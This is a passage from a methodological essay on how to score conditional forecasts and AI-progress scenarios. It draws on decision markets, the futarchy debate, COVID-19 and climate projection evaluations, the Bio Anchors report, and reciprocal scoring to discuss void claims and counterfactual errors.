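| 4 | Void | 0.49 |
| Average of scored claims | 0.065 | 0.225 |

Ruth's average is much better, but Paul beat her on both claims that can be compared, where his average is 0.025. Paul also got two harder questions wrong. It would be reasonable to report that separately, but it doesn't show how Ruth would have done on them.

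To compare two forecasters fairly, their conditions have to match as well as their claims. If Ruth predicts what will follow if China nationalizes its AI research, and Paul predicts what will follow if Chinese leaders start taking AGI seriously, they are answering different questions, even if their predictions are worded the same. A fair comparison also covers only the kind of future that arrived. If both forecasters published one set of claims for fast AI progress and one for slow, and progress is slow, the scores can't show who understood the fast case better.

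### Conditional claims and causal claims

A conditional claim can be correct even if its condition has no effect on the outcome. CMU Delphi's *Causal Inference for Social Mobility and COVID-19* (2021) points out that mask use and cases can rise together without masks causing any cases. Likewise, an aeroplane's seatbelt sign tends to come on when there is turbulence, but the sign doesn't cause the turbulence.

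An example with invented figures for mask mandates shows how much the two kinds of claim can differ. Half of all counties have a growing outbreak and half are calm. A mandate lowers the chance of a surge in cases from 80 to 60 percent in counties with a growing outbreak and from 10 to 5 percent in calm ones. But officials respond to outbreaks, so they impose mandates in 90 percent of the counties with a growing outbreak and only 10 percent of the calm ones.

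| | Chance of a surge with a mandate | Chance of a surge without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Among counties as officials actually chose | 54.5% | 17% |
| If officials made the same choice everywhere | 32.5% | 45% |

The top row contains conditional probabilities. A forecaster who says "if this county gets a mandate, there is a 54.5 percent chance of a surge" is right and will get the best possible expected score. The bottom row contains the causal effects, and there the mandate helps. Statisticians write the top row as P(surge | mandate) and the bottom row as P(surge | do(mandate)), where "do" means that someone imposes the mandate regardless of what would normally lead to one.

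Scoring rules for conditional claims reward a correct prediction that one event will follow another, so a good score doesn't show that the first event caused the second. Suppose that China does mobilize and then steals an American model. The claim that theft follows mobilization would score well, but an impressive American system could have prompted both, and the theft would then have happened even without the mobilization. *AI 2027* makes a causal claim, because it describes the mobilization as the reason China's agencies redouble their plans to steal a model. To test that claim, a grader has to estimate what China would have done if it hadn't mobilized.

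The difference matters most to readers who want to act on a scenario. In the A-B-C example, a takeover has a probability of 0.5 with automation and 0.2 without it. An official who opposes takeovers might conclude that banning automated coding would make one less likely. That follows only if automation leads to takeovers. Worry about a foreign rival might instead lead a government both to push companies to automate and to take control of them, and a ban wouldn't remove that worry.

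### Decision markets

In a *decision market*, traders bet on what will happen under each of several options, and someone then uses the prices to choose. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed such markets in 1999, suggested calling off the bets on every option the decision maker rejects. He later gave the name *futarchy* to a form of government in which voters decide what they want and markets decide how to get it. Small versions exist, and according to *Where are all the decision markets*, a platform called MetaDAO runs start-ups this way, passing a proposal only if traders expect it to raise the price of the start-up's token.

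These markets show what happens to the refund rule when forecasts influence which condition arises. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast.

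If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and calls off the bets on solar. Her valuable correction to the solar forecast goes unscored, and since she had nothing to add about wind, she earns zero. If she claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She then gets paid for correcting the solar forecast, with an expected gain of 2/9 under the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score. No one will test her false claim about wind, and the company ends up with what she believes is the worse investment.

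Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm noticed this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker follows a fixed rule, such as always picking the option with the best forecast, no scoring method can make honesty about every option the expert's only best strategy. This is because two experts who differ only in their beliefs about an option the rule will reject face the same payoffs, so no payment can get different answers from them.

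Chen and colleagues showed that scoring can reward honest forecasts if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker picks at random, with probabilities that can favour the better option, then divides the forecast's score by the probability of choosing that option. If the company chooses wind 90 percent of the time and solar 10 percent, it multiplies a solar forecast's score by 10 when it tests solar. On average, each forecast counts as much as it would if the company were certain to test it. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for all the questions only if any of them might be graded and the less likely ones count for more.

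Honest forecasts require the company to sometimes make the choice that looks worse. If it does so only rarely, the multiplier becomes very large. This method mostly can't be used for scenarios, because nobody can randomize whether China mobilizes. A grader could still use the weighting, counting a claim five times if its condition came about after having a 20 percent chance. But the grader would need a trustworthy probability for the condition, and authors have a reason to overstate it, since a higher probability means a smaller multiplier on their errors.

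Forecasters also have a reason to steer decisions towards the option that is easiest to predict. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 percent and 25 percent. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the decision maker picks the first option, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If she instead reports 20 percent for the first option and 25 percent for the second, the decision maker picks the second, and her expected score improves to 0.19, because a 25 percent event is easier to forecast than a 50 percent one.

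In that example she is at least honest about the option that gets tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that if forecasts can influence the conditions at all, ordinary scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty even about the conditions that arise. In their proof, an honest forecast brings about the hard-to-predict condition, while a particular false one brings about an easy one.

One of their remedies is to subtract the difficulty of the question from the score. In the example, the 0.25 and the 0.19 both come entirely from difficulty, so the forecaster scores zero whether or not she lies. But estimating the difficulty requires at least two outcomes under each condition that arises, and a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI will have only one.

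### The 2025 dispute over futarchy

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that decision markets fail even if traders are well informed and nobody manipulates them. In the post's example, traders bet on two coins, each with its own market. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59 percent chance) or always lands tails (41 percent chance). When the markets close, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per ticket if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

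Traders should pay more for coin B, even though coin A is slightly more likely to land heads and would have the higher price if prices matched the odds. If coin B is the always-heads coin, other traders may find out and bid the price up, in which case the organizer will flip it and the ticket will pay $1. If it is the always-tails coin, they may find out and bid the price down, in which case the organizer won't flip it and ticket holders will get their money back instead of losing it.

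Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money market Manifold, ran the experiment, with the nature of coin B announced 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that coin B quickly rose to about 90 percent. Part of Dynomight's objection was old. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had argued in 2015 that these markets estimate conditional probabilities, when decisions need causal ones. Dynomight added a proof that no payout formula can fix the prices if the organizer calls off bets below some price. The proof relies on much the same fact as Othman and Sandholm's result, which is that a trader's beliefs about called-off cases can't affect the payout.

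In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the prices were badly biased, but he attributed the bias to decisions being based on information that comes out after traders set the price. He had been discussing this *decision selection bias* since 1999. He proposed letting people with inside information trade, announcing the time of a decision just before making it, and making some decisions at random.

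Dynomight had also described a version in which the bias lasts right up to the decision. Every day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer settles the markets at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer reveals the nature of coin B. The two are equally likely to come first. A ticket on coin B then gets called off only if the coin is a tails coin and the reveal comes first, which has a probability of 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.205. The fair price is the chance of heads divided by the chance that the bet stands:

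0.59 / (1 − 0.205) = 0.74

Coin B should therefore trade at about 74 cents until the reveal, and if the markets settle before then, the organizer will flip the worse coin. Hanson agreed that this price would be misleading too, and suggested adding "wait and decide later" as an option in a new market before each possible decision.

The Manifold newsletter mostly agreed with Hanson. It compared the two-coin market to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elections that takes some contrivance to exploit, and noted that real decision makers rarely have exact odds or a set time when the facts will be revealed. It also described a second test, in which Manifold users chose their moves in a rock-paper-scissors match by decision market and won 4–3. This is weak evidence, as the newsletter more or less admits, because a team playing at random would win such a match half the time.

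The two sides agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how often real decisions follow the harmful order. Decisions in AI policy probably often do. Suppose traders in a market bet on whether a serious AI accident will happen if governments pause development next year. Governments are more likely to pause after seeing something frightening, so a high price may reflect whatever frightened them and not any harm from pausing.

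The dispute also suggests that conditional prices are least trustworthy when the condition is unlikely to be met. One of Dynomight's readers argued that the bias matters mainly for options that traders expect the organizer to reject, since a trader whose bid might get an option chosen has to care whether it is good. A commenter on *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* adds that a trader who sees a price of 10 percent and thinks it should be 5 percent has little reason to correct it if the market will probably be void. Graders should therefore be wary of using such a market as a baseline for an unlikely branch of a scenario.

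### Forecasts that change their own condition

Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome it describes. Suppose health officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster gives a wave of infections more than a 50 percent chance, and distancing always prevents the wave. If she forecasts 90 percent, officials act and there is no wave, but if she forecasts 10 percent, they do nothing and the wave comes. Boeken and colleagues use this case, in which any probability she publishes will be wrong, to show that a *self-defeating* forecast may have no correct version.

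She can avoid the problem by forecasting that there will be a wave if there is no distancing, and none if there is. Both parts of this forecast stay correct after officials read it. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition. If her warning also frightens people into staying at home whatever officials decide, the chance of a wave without distancing depends on what she publishes, and there may again be no correct forecast. Forecasters can also avoid the problem by looking only a short way ahead. Some COVID-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland did this, reasoning that new health measures would hardly affect the next few weeks.

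Conditioning still doesn't make the warning testable. Officials read the forecast and choose distancing, so only the forecaster's claim that there will be no wave with distancing gets a score. Her claim that there would be a wave without distancing, which is why they acted, is void because that condition never came about.

The AI Futures Project is now in a similar position. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term roughly means an AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In the same post, they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace frontier AI development, ideally through an industry-wide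 pause followed by an international agreement.

If companies or governments took that advice in early 2027, much of the forecast would become void.

| Claim | After a substantial slowdown in early 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | Still gradable |
| A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 | Void |
| AIs able to automate all white-collar work arrive before 2028 | Void |
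| If an American company trains such a researcher soon, China can probably steal the training recipe | Void if no company trains one |
| The dates in *AI 2027* | Graded as published |

The last row follows because the team did not clearly state this condition until August 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions that the team edited its supporting documents to add the assumption of full speed. For any forecast published before that edit, a grader should use the unedited versions.

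Forecasters can honestly predict a danger and urge people to prevent it, as doctors often do. But the condition has to be more precise than "substantial". If one company pauses for two months while its rivals carry on, the authors could call the forecast void or still in force, and they will be tempted to wait and choose whichever makes them look better. They could settle this now by naming a minimum length for the pause and the companies that would have to take part.

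If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 despite a slowdown, the claim should stay void in the score, with the early arrival noted beside it. There is a case for giving credit, since the researcher would presumably have arrived at least as early without the slowdown. But a grader who counts the hits from slowdown futures and voids the misses would reward exaggeration.

Conditioning on no slowdown removes only one of the ways a forecast can make itself wrong. A widely read forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 might attract investors, persuade a rival company to hurry, or lead researchers to move from improving AI to making it safe. Each of these would change the arrival date even if nobody deliberately slowed down. Nobody knows how large these effects are, and they may partly cancel out.

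The condition also has two readings, which is the mask-mandate problem again. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which AI progress is fast enough to produce a superhuman researcher in 2027 and one in which it isn't. In the fast world, alarming results lead to a deliberate slowdown 60 percent of the time. In the other world, one happens 10 percent of the time. If nobody ever slowed down, the researcher would arrive in 2027 with a probability of 50 percent. But among the futures where nobody happens to slow down, the probability is only:

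(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31

The team wants the first number, since it describes its forecasts as being about progress at the fastest technically feasible speed, but the refund rule rewards forecasting the second. A forecaster who answered the team's question perfectly would say 50 percent, but only 31 percent of the graded claims would come true. In this example, the team would look overconfident because its warnings worked best in the most dangerous futures, so fewer of those were left to grade.

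## Estimating what would have happened on the branch not taken

A void claim gets no score, but readers may still want to know whether its author understood the subject. To judge that, a grader has to estimate what would have happened if the claim's condition had been met. Epidemiologists and climate scientists have more practice at this than AI forecasters, because they often publish projections for conditions that never quite occur.

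### Two errors behind one gap

Suppose a model projects 100 hospital admissions in a town if half the residents take a vaccine. Only 40 percent take it, and the hospital admits 95 people. The projection looks excellent, since it missed by only 5. But suppose there would have been just 80 admissions if half the town had taken the vaccine. The model was then 20 too high about the situation it described, and low uptake hid most of this by adding 15 admissions:

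100 − 95 = (100 − 80) + (80 − 95) = 20 − 15 = 5

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between projection and observation this way. The 20 is the *model error* (they call it "model miscalibration"), the error the projection would have had even if its assumed conditions had occurred. The 15 is the *scenario deviation*, which arises because those conditions did not occur. They also define a "total error" as the sum of the two absolute values, which is 35 here.

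The two errors can also be in the same direction. If a rival model had projected 60 admissions at 50 percent uptake, its projection would have been 20 too low for that uptake and 35 below the 95 actual admissions. A grader who looked only at the gaps between projected and actual admissions would call the first model seven times as accurate as its rival, although both were wrong by 20 about what would have happened at 50 percent uptake.

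Howerton and Lessler argue that model error matters most because people make decisions by comparing the modelled conditions. An official considering a campaign to raise uptake to 50 percent needs to know how many admissions to expect if it works. The model that came within 5 of the truth would have overstated that number by a quarter.

Nobody observed the 80. A grader can rerun the model with the actual uptake of 40 percent, but can't observe what would have happened in the town at 50 percent. The model's error at 40 percent is not a safe substitute for its error at 50 percent, because two models can be equally wrong at 40 percent and differ widely at 50 percent.

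### Three ways to estimate the missing outcome

Howerton and Lessler compare three methods:

- **Closest scenario:** score only the projections whose assumed conditions were close to what happened, and ignore the remaining difference.
- **Error fitting:** rerun the model for many places with each place's actual conditions, measure the errors, and work out how they change as the conditions change.
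- **Outcome fitting:** use the real outcomes in many places to work out how the outcome depends on the condition, then estimate what each place would have seen under the assumed condition.

The following numbers for the town are also invented, and show how the methods work. When the model is rerun at 40 percent uptake, it projects 112 admissions, which is 17 too many. In similar towns, for every ten-point increase in uptake, the model's error grows by 3 admissions and actual admissions fall by 15.

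| Method | Calculation | Estimated model error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closest scenario | 100 − 95 | 5 |
| Error fitting | 17 + 3 | 20 |
| Outcome fitting | 100 − (95 − 15) | 20 |

To see how well the methods work when the data are less tidy, Howerton and Lessler simulated epidemics in 50 places. Between 30 and 50 percent of people in each place took a vaccine, and the disease spread faster in some places than in others. Several models with slightly wrong assumptions about the disease projected the size of each outbreak at exactly 30 and 50 percent uptake. Because the epidemics were simulated, Howerton and Lessler could calculate what would have happened at those levels.

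The closest-scenario method gave biased estimates in both scenarios, and the bias was larger in places where uptake was further from the assumed level. Error fitting and outcome fitting were more accurate, and they estimated the average error about equally well. To compare the full distribution of errors across places, a statistical test was run for each of 20 combinations of model and scenario. It found no significant difference between the estimated and true distributions in 14 combinations for error fitting and 10 for outcome fitting.

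These results come from favourable conditions. The statistical fits could use each place's true rate of spread, the reruns were unbiased and exact, and the models left out nothing fundamental about how the disease worked. Even so, outcome fitting overestimated outbreaks at low uptake in places where the disease spread fastest.

Howerton and Lessler still prefer outcome fitting in most cases. It can use established methods of causal inference, and its mistakes affect every model equally, so it can still show which model was best. It also avoids reruns, which are easy to contaminate with hindsight. They recommend error fitting where the models capture something a simple statistical fit would miss, such as herd immunity, and they recommend using both methods where possible.

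Hindsight is an even bigger problem for a scenario told as prose. Many of the claims in *AI 2027* rest only on the authors' judgment, and by the time anyone asks them to redo a chapter with the right conditions, they know how events turned out. Howerton and Lessler suggest building a simple stand-in for a model before the outcome is known. For a scenario, the closest equivalent would be a table of the authors' probabilities on several branches.

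### The COVID-19 projections

The closest-scenario method has had a large real-world trial. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asked teams of modellers to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same sets of assumptions. It published 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, each with four to nine teams and projections for 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined high and low values of two uncertain conditions, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread.

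In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023), Howerton, Contamin and colleagues graded the conditions and the projections separately. They found data to check 19 of the conditions, and for 14 the actual value fell between the high and low values. But unexpected variants invalidated the assumptions in half of the published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The hub cancelled another round because Omicron arrived before the round was released.

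To grade the projections, Howerton and colleagues dropped every week after an unexpected variant had become dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario closest to reality, or two when they couldn't choose between them. This left 31 percent of the scenario-week combinations. In that set, the 95 percent intervals of the hub's combined projection contained the true value about 79 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for the median individual model.

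The combined projection was overconfident but useful. Its error score was 39 to 58 percent better than that of a model assuming no change from current levels. The projection did worse than a series of forecasts made four weeks ahead, though those could use much more recent data. It correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

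The hub's worst results came in two rounds before the Delta wave. Both rounds' scenarios bracketed Delta's actual transmissibility, so an error in that assumption can't explain the miss. Howerton and colleagues think the likely causes include vaccine protection fading faster than expected and people changing their behaviour during a lull in early summer. In the first Omicron wave, by contrast, both the assumptions and the projections were good.

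Howerton and colleagues also looked for errors that cancelled out. If the models were well calibrated, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections. This was true in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections with less realistic assumptions did better, which suggests that errors in the assumptions sometimes offset errors in the hub's models.

Emily Howerton and Justin Lessler worked on this evaluation, and two years later they advised using the closest-scenario method only when the alternatives are impossible. The 79 percent figure still reflects some deviation between the scenarios and reality as well as model error, and nobody knows whether that deviation makes the models look better or worse than they were. A grader who scores AI scenarios when their conditions were "near enough" to being met can expect the same problem.

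### Climate projections after correcting for emissions

Climate projections have a longer record. A projection of global temperature needs estimates of how strongly greenhouse gases and other drivers will change the planet's energy balance (the *forcing*) and how much the planet will warm in response. Climate models are meant to get the response right. The forcing depends mainly on future emissions, which in turn depend on economic growth, technology and policy. Climate scientists have no special ability to predict these.

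*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterwards, up to 2017 at the latest. The projected temperature trends were consistent with observations in 10 of the 17 projections, and the projected warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations in 14.

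The best-known case is a set of climate projections that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. Their middle scenario, B, overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, but its forcing also grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21 percent too much warming per unit of forcing, which is consistent with observations given the uncertainty in the data.

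This kind of correction made some projections look better and others worse, which doesn't support the suspicion that it simply excuses bad forecasts. Five projections went from inconsistent to consistent, but one went the other way. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The correction raised eight scores, lowered eight and left one unchanged, and the average stayed at 0.69.

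| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Mitchell's projection is a real example of the error hidden in the vaccine calculation. Like several others from the 1970s, it did not account for the time oceans take to absorb heat, so it overestimated warming per unit of forcing. It also included only carbon dioxide as a driver, so it underestimated forcing. The two errors cancelled, and its projected temperatures were almost exactly right.

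Scenario C's fall is partly due to the correction, which assumes that warming rises in a straight line with forcing. That assumption is unreliable when the projected forcing is very different from the real one, as in Scenario C, where projected forcing stopped growing after 2000.

The economist McKitrick (2020) disputes the whole correction. He argues that the forcing data drift over time in a way that the temperature data don't, so an ordinary regression of one on the other can look far more precise than it is. When he used a different regression on the projections from 1988 onwards, the models still agreed with the observations, but only because the range of plausible values for the real climate was so wide that it included zero. The range is that wide partly because his method, as he admits, discards a lot of information. But he is right that "consistent with observations" means little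 if almost any forecast would have passed.

### Bio Anchors and the wrong input

An AI forecast that consists of a calculation can be corrected in the same way. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors* estimated how much computing power training an AGI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when that much would be available. Its central estimate for AGI was in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) asked why a report that got so much right about the role of computing power arrived at a date that now seems about twenty years too late.

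He traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, but later data indicated about 200 percent. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, in which the computing power needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, or a 68 percent improvement a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress towards AGI might be slower than progress on a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

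Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who examined Tom Davidson's update of Cotra's model. Crox replaced the inputs with measurements from the research group Epoch AI. "Effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) had been growing 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold previously assumed. With the new inputs, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

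A much simpler calculation shows why this input matters so much. Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The number of years needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | A trillionfold increase after 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As assumed | 3.6 | 2042 |
| Everything corrected except algorithmic progress | 4.6 | 2038 |
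| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 2033 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7 | 2032 |

A wrong input is a model error if the forecaster predicted it, and a scenario deviation if they only assumed it. Climate scientists present their emissions as assumptions, but Cotra predicted algorithmic progress as one of the steps towards her date, so getting it wrong should count fully against the published forecast. Correcting the input helps someone decide whether to reuse the rest of the model, but it doesn't improve the forecast's grade.

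The replacement value is also an estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, ranging from 2.8-fold progress a year (the required computing power halves every eight months) to about fourfold a year. In the simple calculation, that range moves the date by about a year and a half.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes Alexander's diagnosis and attributes much of the speed-up to test-time compute, the extra computing power that newer models use while working out an answer. On that view, the relationship between computing power and ability changed, and Cotra's method relied on that relationship. It adds that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. A reader replied that test-time compute soon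 becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't substitute for much growth in training. If the paper's criticism is right, Crox's rerun gets a plausible date from a model that has this relationship wrong, much as Mitchell got the right temperatures.

The rerun is better than a pure refit because Epoch AI's figures came from data on computing and algorithms, and nobody chose them to produce a particular date. But AGI had not arrived, so Alexander could compare the new date only with other forecasters' current views. Agreement with those views isn't evidence that the model works, especially as everyone has seen the same six years of progress.

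A model with an adjustable growth rate can produce almost any date. In the simple calculation, growth of 6.3-fold a year gives 2035 and growth of 15.8-fold gives 2030. If a grader can choose the rate after seeing the outcome, a match is not evidence that the model is accurate, because the grader could have picked the rate that produces it.

The rerun also assumes that Cotra would have used the corrected growth rates and left the rest of the model alone. In 2020, a model that gave 2030 would have surprised many readers. She might have published it anyway, or looked harder for reasons to raise the amount of computing power required.

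### Keeping only the model runs that fit

Lifland and colleagues used a different kind of correction in November 2026. Their model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts when AI will reach various milestones. It draws many sets of values for its uncertain inputs and calculates a future from each. After METR's report on Anthropic, they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026.

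Filtering the runs this way changed the forecast a lot. In August, the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, and Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. In the filtered runs, the median date for that milestone was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

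Filtering is a reasonable way to update a forecast. If a model generates 1,000 plausible futures and 960 of them contradict a new measurement, a forecaster should give more weight to the other 40. But the procedure assumes that one of the 40 is roughly right. It can't show that the model is wrong, because every surviving run came from the same model.

Suppose the team had started out 80 percent confident in the model's structure, and that the structure gave the observed speed-up a 4 percent chance. Some rival structure had the other 20 percent of their confidence and gave the speed-up a 30 percent chance. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the original structure is right after the measurement:

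(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.35

These invented numbers show that a surprise of this size can be stronger evidence that a model is wrong than that its fastest runs are right. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for why their model had been wrong, including changes to its structure, but could not reach strong conclusions. They also used simpler extrapolations that didn't depend on the filtered runs. Most of these put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028, later than the filtered median.

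Filtering and the closest-scenario method both discard whatever doesn't resemble reality, but they select on different things. Howerton and colleagues selected scenarios by conditions such as vaccine uptake, then scored them on hospital admissions. Lifland and colleagues selected runs by the speed-up, which the model itself predicts. The filtered runs match the speed-up because the team removed all the runs that didn't, so the match is not evidence for the model.

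The filter also inherits any mistake in METR's estimate, such as a wrong guess about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. If he is right and METR gave this too little weight, the filter kept the wrong runs.

A fitted model can still be tested on data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several kinds of curve to past results on four measures of AI ability, then compares how well each predicts results left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than two lines with different slopes. Lifland and colleagues could similarly filter only on the speed-up in May 2026 and check how many of the remaining runs reach 1.7 by November. Better still, they could record what the filtered runs predict for mid-2027 and compare that with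 the next measurement.

Such a test would also need the model to stay the same for a while. Less than three months before the filtering, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* changed how the model estimates the computing power needed for full coding automation. The model had used METR's time horizons, but the team now preferred to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. The team gave good reasons for the change, but a model that changes every quarter can't build up a track record.

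### What could replace the 50 places

Error fitting and outcome fitting both need many comparable cases in which the condition took different values. The world as a whole is only one case, so a grader of AI scenarios has to look for variation inside it.

| Possible cases | A claim they might help to test | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | Automating more research makes a company's models improve faster | Few companies, which learn from each other |
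| Countries | A national push narrows the gap with the leader | Few countries with advanced AI, and large differences between them |
| US states | AI reduces the hiring of junior programmers | Tells little about global events |
| Kinds of task | AI that masters AI research soon matches experts in other fields | The same models drive progress in every field |

Companies seem the most natural choice to compare, since they differ in how much of their research they automate and the leading ones increasingly publish internal data, but there are very few of them. In Naam's comparison, for example, one set of benchmark-based estimates was 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. Because a straight line fits any two points, data from two companies can't show how progress depends on automation.

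Companies also affect each other, which the simulated towns did not. Suppose one company pauses and a rival keeps going. Some of the first company's customers and researchers move to the rival, which then speeds up. Comparing the two companies will exaggerate the effect of a pause and give little evidence about what would happen if both paused.

The limited range of the data is another problem. In Howerton and Lessler's simulation, actual uptake varied between 30 and 50 percent, so the data nearly reached the two levels in the scenarios. But if no company has yet automated all its research, a curve fitted to companies that have automated some of it has to be extrapolated beyond anything observed, and the interesting claims in *AI 2027* are about that unobserved range.

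Comparing different kinds of task is a more promising way to test the argument Tadepalli cited, that progress will be slower outside AI research because data are harder to collect there. Tasks vary widely in how easily a computer can check the answer and how much data exists. A grader could measure how fast AI improves on 50 kinds of task and see whether progress is slower where data are scarce. If scarcity made little difference, the authors' claim would look stronger even before any company had automated its research.

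The 50 tasks aren't independent, because the same new model reaches every field at once. This matters less when comparing tasks with each other, since a release that improves all of them equally leaves the differences unchanged. But that also means the comparison can't show what would have happened without the release. Comparing US states has the same limit. It could help test whether AI adoption reduces hiring, but it can't show what would have happened without a Chinese national push, because all 50 states are exposed to it.

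The largest steps in a scenario usually have no comparable cases. To decide what would have happened if China had mobilized in 2026, for example, a grader has to rely on someone's judgment and find ways to make it as good as possible.

### Scoring judgments that have no answer

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way to reward careful answers to questions that nobody can ever resolve. An organizer recruits two groups of skilled forecasters. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer and scores better the closer the prediction is. The groups can't communicate, so the most obvious way to match the other group is to work out the true answer and assume that they will do the same.

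They first tested this on questions that did have answers, where it produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did. They then had top forecasters use it to estimate how different policies, most of which would not be adopted, would affect deaths from COVID-19.

In the A-B-C scenario, the author's two void claims were a 0.5 chance of the takeover and a 0.4 chance of the treaty. Suppose two groups agree that the chances were 0.45 and 0.15. If they are right, the takeover forecast's average Brier score would have been 0.05² = 0.0025 worse than the best possible forecast's, and the treaty forecast's would have been 0.25² = 0.0625 worse. A grader could publish these figures beside the actual score, as long as nobody adds them to it.

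The method works less well when a good forecaster disagrees with everyone else. If she thinks the right answer is 60 percent but expects the other group to say 35, her best strategy is to write 35. If both groups share a mistake, forecasters will score well for repeating it, and nothing will ever correct it. This is a serious weakness for questions about AI, where skilled forecasters have held very different views and the majority may have little relevant experience. Including some questions that will soon have answers provides a partial check, because it shows how well the groups forecast on the subject.

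IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Forecasters in the programme estimated what would have happened in simulated worlds, including the strategy game Civilization V, if something had gone differently. The organizers could rerun a simulation from the same point with one thing changed and score the forecasts against the result. This makes it possible to find out which people and methods are good at counterfactuals before trusting them with questions about real events.

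But skill at such games may not carry over to real politics. A game has fixed rules that a player can learn, and its leaders behave much more simply than the Chinese Communist Party. For AI, a grader could use existing tabletop exercises. Several groups of players could start from the same position, half with a Chinese national push and half without one. Outside judges who hadn't seen the results would then predict the difference. This would test how well the judges understand the way people play the exercise, which is closer to the real question than Civilization V but still some way from it.

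Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin (1996) took a less numerical approach in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, setting out six criteria for a sound counterfactual. We can illustrate what each criterion requires with the claim that if China had mobilized in mid-2026, it would have stolen a leading American model by February 2027.

| Criterion | What it requires here |
| --- | --- |
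| Clarity | Define both mobilization and theft precisely |
| Logical consistency | Don't assume that China mobilizes while American companies fail to notice |
| Minimal rewriting of history | Find the smallest plausible change that would have led to mobilization |
| Consistency with theory | Use a well-supported account of how states respond to a rival's lead |
| Consistency with statistics | Check how often state hackers have succeeded against well-defended targets in about eight months |
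| Projectability | Derive a prediction that real evidence can test |

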